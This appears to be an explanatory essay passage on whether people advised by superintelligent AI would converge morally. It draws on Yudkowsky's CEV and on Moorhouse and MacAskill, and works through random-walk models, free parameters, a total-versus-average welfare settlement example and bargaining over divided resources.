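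Where people's predicted wishes diverge, the system would leave the options open and wait for them to decide. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to predict, Yudkowsky wanted the attempt to fail "visibly and safely", for example by shutting down. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes a later explanation in which he says that a single person's informed wishes might also diverge.

This works well for choices that can wait, but leaving a question open often favours whoever prefers things as they are. Suppose A and B have accepted that the drug-use site would save three lives a year, which puts their scores at +2 and −2, and further reflection wouldn't change either score. A system that declined to take sides would leave the site closed, as B wants, and three people the site could have saved would die each year.

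Yudkowsky thought it "quite unlikely" that reflection would lead everyone to one moral theory. He also meant the proposal as a way of asking what humanity wants, after which people's informed wishes might replace it with something else. Within two days of writing it, he had decided that the rules about agreement might not belong in the starting design. If people must compromise on every change, they will find it very hard to agree on a better way to make decisions.

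### Why agreement might not last

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how far people would agree if they had superintelligent advice and the resources of many galaxies, and whether most people with power would discover what makes the future good and be motivated to bring it about. They assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so a small moral mistake could waste nearly all of it. This standard is much stricter than the one for agreeing on a tax or drug policy, and they think people probably won't meet it.

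Some philosophers accept that many moral disagreements today are really about facts, and that people with very different outlooks value health, wealth and freedom. But these things are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want will both try to cure malaria. With much more advanced technology, the first might want to create minds in constant bliss with hardly any wishes, while the second might see little value in such minds.

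Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who leave the same spot and walk 10 metres will still be close together, but after 100 miles they could be very far apart. In a footnote to the version on the Effective Altruism Forum, they model reflection as a random walk. In a simpler version of their model, each person's view moves along a line in random steps with a standard deviation of 1. After t steps, the typical gap between two people is

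√(2t),

which is 14 after 100 steps and 141 after 10,000.

In this model, nothing draws people's views together. Suppose instead that before each random step, each person moves 10% of the way back towards a common point. The typical gap then levels off at √(2/(1 − 0.9²)), or about 3.2. Even if they move back only 1% of the way each time, it levels off at about 10. So the model doesn't show that reflection would drive people apart, because that depends on whether anything draws them together.

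### Moral truth and free parameters

If moral realism is true, people could come to agree by learning the moral truth. In the PhilPapers Survey, 62% of philosophers favoured realism and 26% opposed it. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that realism makes shared beliefs more likely, but they worry that people wouldn't act on them, since most people might find the truth strange or demanding. If moral beliefs are motivating in themselves, people may avoid learning a truth that would require them to give up a great deal. If they aren't, people may accept the truth but not change their behaviour, as many do after deciding that they ought to give more to charity.

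This worry is weaker for people who sincerely want to do right, but it doesn't disappear. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish wanting to do whatever is best from wanting to do some particular thing that one believes is best. Someone who has spent a lifetime protecting forests may be sincere and still refuse to give them up if an adviser shows that something else matters more.

If moral realism is false, there is no moral truth for people to discover by reflecting, so they would have to converge for some other reason. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that they would, because ethics has many "free parameters", settings that a moral view needs in order to rank outcomes precisely but that neither facts nor logic determine. One example would be how bad it is to condone drug use, which A sets at 1 and B at 5.

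People who share a moral theory can still disagree about its free parameters. Two utilitarians may both want as much happiness as possible but disagree about which experiences are happiest, and so about which kinds of mind to create. People who value several things have to decide how to trade them off, and whether the tenth unit of something is worth as much as the first. Reflection has free parameters too, such as how much weight to give a simple theory when it conflicts with a strong intuition. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it would be a remarkable coincidence if people who started with different intuitions chose the same settings for them all.

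They may be asking for more precision than most decisions need. For example, A and B have different settings but approve of the same policy whenever the site saves more than 5 lives. Free parameters lead to conflict when the best action under one setting is bad under another, and Moorhouse and MacAskill expect this to happen much more often when people can shape the future in detail.

### What their critics say

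Some readers told Moorhouse and MacAskill that, after reflection, they would expect to want other people to get whatever those people want. If everyone came to feel this way, their wishes would be compatible even without a moral truth. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that after so much reflection, you and the other person may both have changed beyond recognition. They compare the readers' expectation to a six-year-old's confidence that a classmate will be a best friend forever. The reply is fair for people who can redesign their own minds, but it has little bearing on disagreements between neighbours who have to vote next year.

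In a comment on a summary of the essay *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), a reader called OscarD suggested that a few people who seek the moral truth could gradually influence everyone else. The random-walk calculation partly supports this, because even a 1% pull stops people from drifting apart indefinitely. Moorhouse replied that mistaken views might spread more easily than true ones. OscarD answered that the truth would still have some influence as long as being true didn't make a view less likely to spread. Neither had evidence about which views spread best among people with superintelligent advice.

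A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, from April 2026, accepted that the best futures are a narrow target but doubted that we should aim for them. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the search for a near-best future to sailing to a small island. The reader preferred to improve the ship, meaning institutions and moral thinking, so that society would reliably move to better places even if it never found the island. Moorhouse told another reader that a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value could be wildly better than today's world. So people who fail to converge on a near-best future might still agree on many improvements.

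### Total and average welfare

Suppose two principals, Tess and Avery, are planning a settlement on another planet. Both want to do right, and their advisers agree on every fact. Tess ranks outcomes by total welfare, the sum of everyone's welfare. Avery ranks them by average welfare, the total divided by the number of people. A welfare of zero means a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

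The advisers predict that a very small settlement will lack doctors, teachers and company, so life there gets better as the settlement grows. Beyond 10,000 people, crowding makes life worse.

| Settlers | Average welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 100 × 40 = 4,000 |
| 1,000 | 70 | 1,000 × 70 = 70,000 |
| 10,000 | 80 | 10,000 × 80 = 800,000 |
| 1 million | 50 | 1,000,000 × 50 = 50 million |
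| 100 million | 10 | 100,000,000 × 10 = 1 billion |

Tess and Avery both want to send 1,000 people if that is the most their ships can carry, and 10,000 if the ships can carry that many. They could plan the settlement together for years without noticing that they disagree.

Then new technology lets the planet support a million people. Tess wants a million, because total welfare would be 50 million instead of 800,000. Avery still wants 10,000, because average welfare would be 80 instead of 50. They are now in conflict, although neither has changed their values or learned anything that the other doesn't know. In general, Tess wants to add people as long as total welfare rises, while Avery wants to stop as soon as the average begins to fall.

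More power also makes losing worse. If the limit is a million people and Avery gets a population of 10,000, Tess gets 1.6% of the total welfare that was possible. If the limit is 100 million, she gets 0.08%. If Tess gets her way instead, Avery gets an average welfare of 50 in the first case and 10 in the second, when 80 was possible.

Avery might want to count everyone alive, not only the settlers. If 10 billion people stay on Earth with a welfare of 60, a settlement of 10,000 people at 80 raises the overall average very slightly, and either of the larger settlements lowers it. So the conflict starts at the same point.

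A well-meaning person could reject both rankings. Tess has to say that 100 million people whose lives are barely good are better than 10,000 who flourish. Avery has to say that adding a person with a good life can make things worse by lowering the average, even if it harms nobody. An adviser could point out these implications, and Tess or Avery might change their mind. But if each accepts the implication and stands by their view, the adviser has no further fact to offer.

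### Dividing what there is

Now suppose there is a second, identical planet, and Tess and Avery take one each. Avery settles 10,000 people at a welfare of 80, and Tess settles 100 million at 10. Total welfare across both planets is just over 1 billion, compared with the 2 billion Tess could have achieved if she had both. If Avery cares only about the average in his own settlement, he gets everything he wanted.

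But if Avery cares about the average across both planets, the division hardly helps him. The overall average is

(800,000 + 1,000,000,000) / (10,000 + 100,000,000) ≈ 10.007,

when it would have been 10 if Tess had taken both planets. His flourishing settlement makes almost no difference, because Tess's planet contains 10,000 times as many people. Dividing resources works well only if each side can largely ignore what the other does with its share.

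MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an easier case in their summary. Environmentalists mainly want to preserve nature on Earth, while total utilitarians want to spread happiness as widely as possible. If the environmentalists keep Earth and the utilitarians take the distant galaxies, both can get nearly everything they want. The utilitarians lose little by giving up one planet, and the environmentalists in this example don't object to what happens elsewhere.

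It also helps that the environmentalists want only a limited amount. Suppose there are 1,000 galaxies. A group that wants just one can have it and leave 99.9% for the other group. If both groups want as many as possible, an equal division gives each 50%. People with ordinary wants might also start collecting galaxies once they have satisfied those wants, so great wealth won't necessarily make them easier to satisfy.

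Two groups that each want all the resources can still both do better than an equal split if they find a use that suits them both. Suppose one group values pleasure and the other wisdom. If a society of happy and wise people achieves 80% of what each group could get from all the resources, both will prefer it to getting half. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such combinations will be rare when each view has very specific requirements. They also warn that similar values don't always make compromise easier. Two people who both care about worship, but worship different gods, may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

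AI advisers could help with these bargains by finding good exchanges and making contracts that neither side can break. If the two sides agreed on the facts, they could no longer make bargains in which each expects to come out ahead because their forecasts differ, but they could still make bargains that depend on valuing different things.

People can also use their differences in values to threaten one another. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he gives her some of his resources. Suppose 1% of all resources goes to carrying out threats and the rest goes to good things. If harms and goods weigh the same, the result is worth 99 − 1 = 98% of the best outcome. If harms weigh 100 times as much, it is worth 99 − 100 = −1%, which is worse than nothing. Two well-meaning principals might never threaten each other, but their bargain could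 still fail if someone else threatened one of them.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that compromise between people who only partly agree is the most likely route to a near-best future, but they don't think it is likely to succeed. MacAskill's best guess is that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is 5–10% of what it could be. This figure is a judgement, not a calculation, and it leaves out the risk of futures with enormous suffering.

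The outcome of a bargain also depends on when people make it. Today nobody knows what they would value after long reflection, so people with different views might accept a fair procedure for dividing resources, since it would protect them whatever values they ended up with. Tess and Avery could agree on a limit to the settlement's population while their ships still carry only 10,000 people. Once the planet can support 100 million, each will know exactly how much they lose under the limit.
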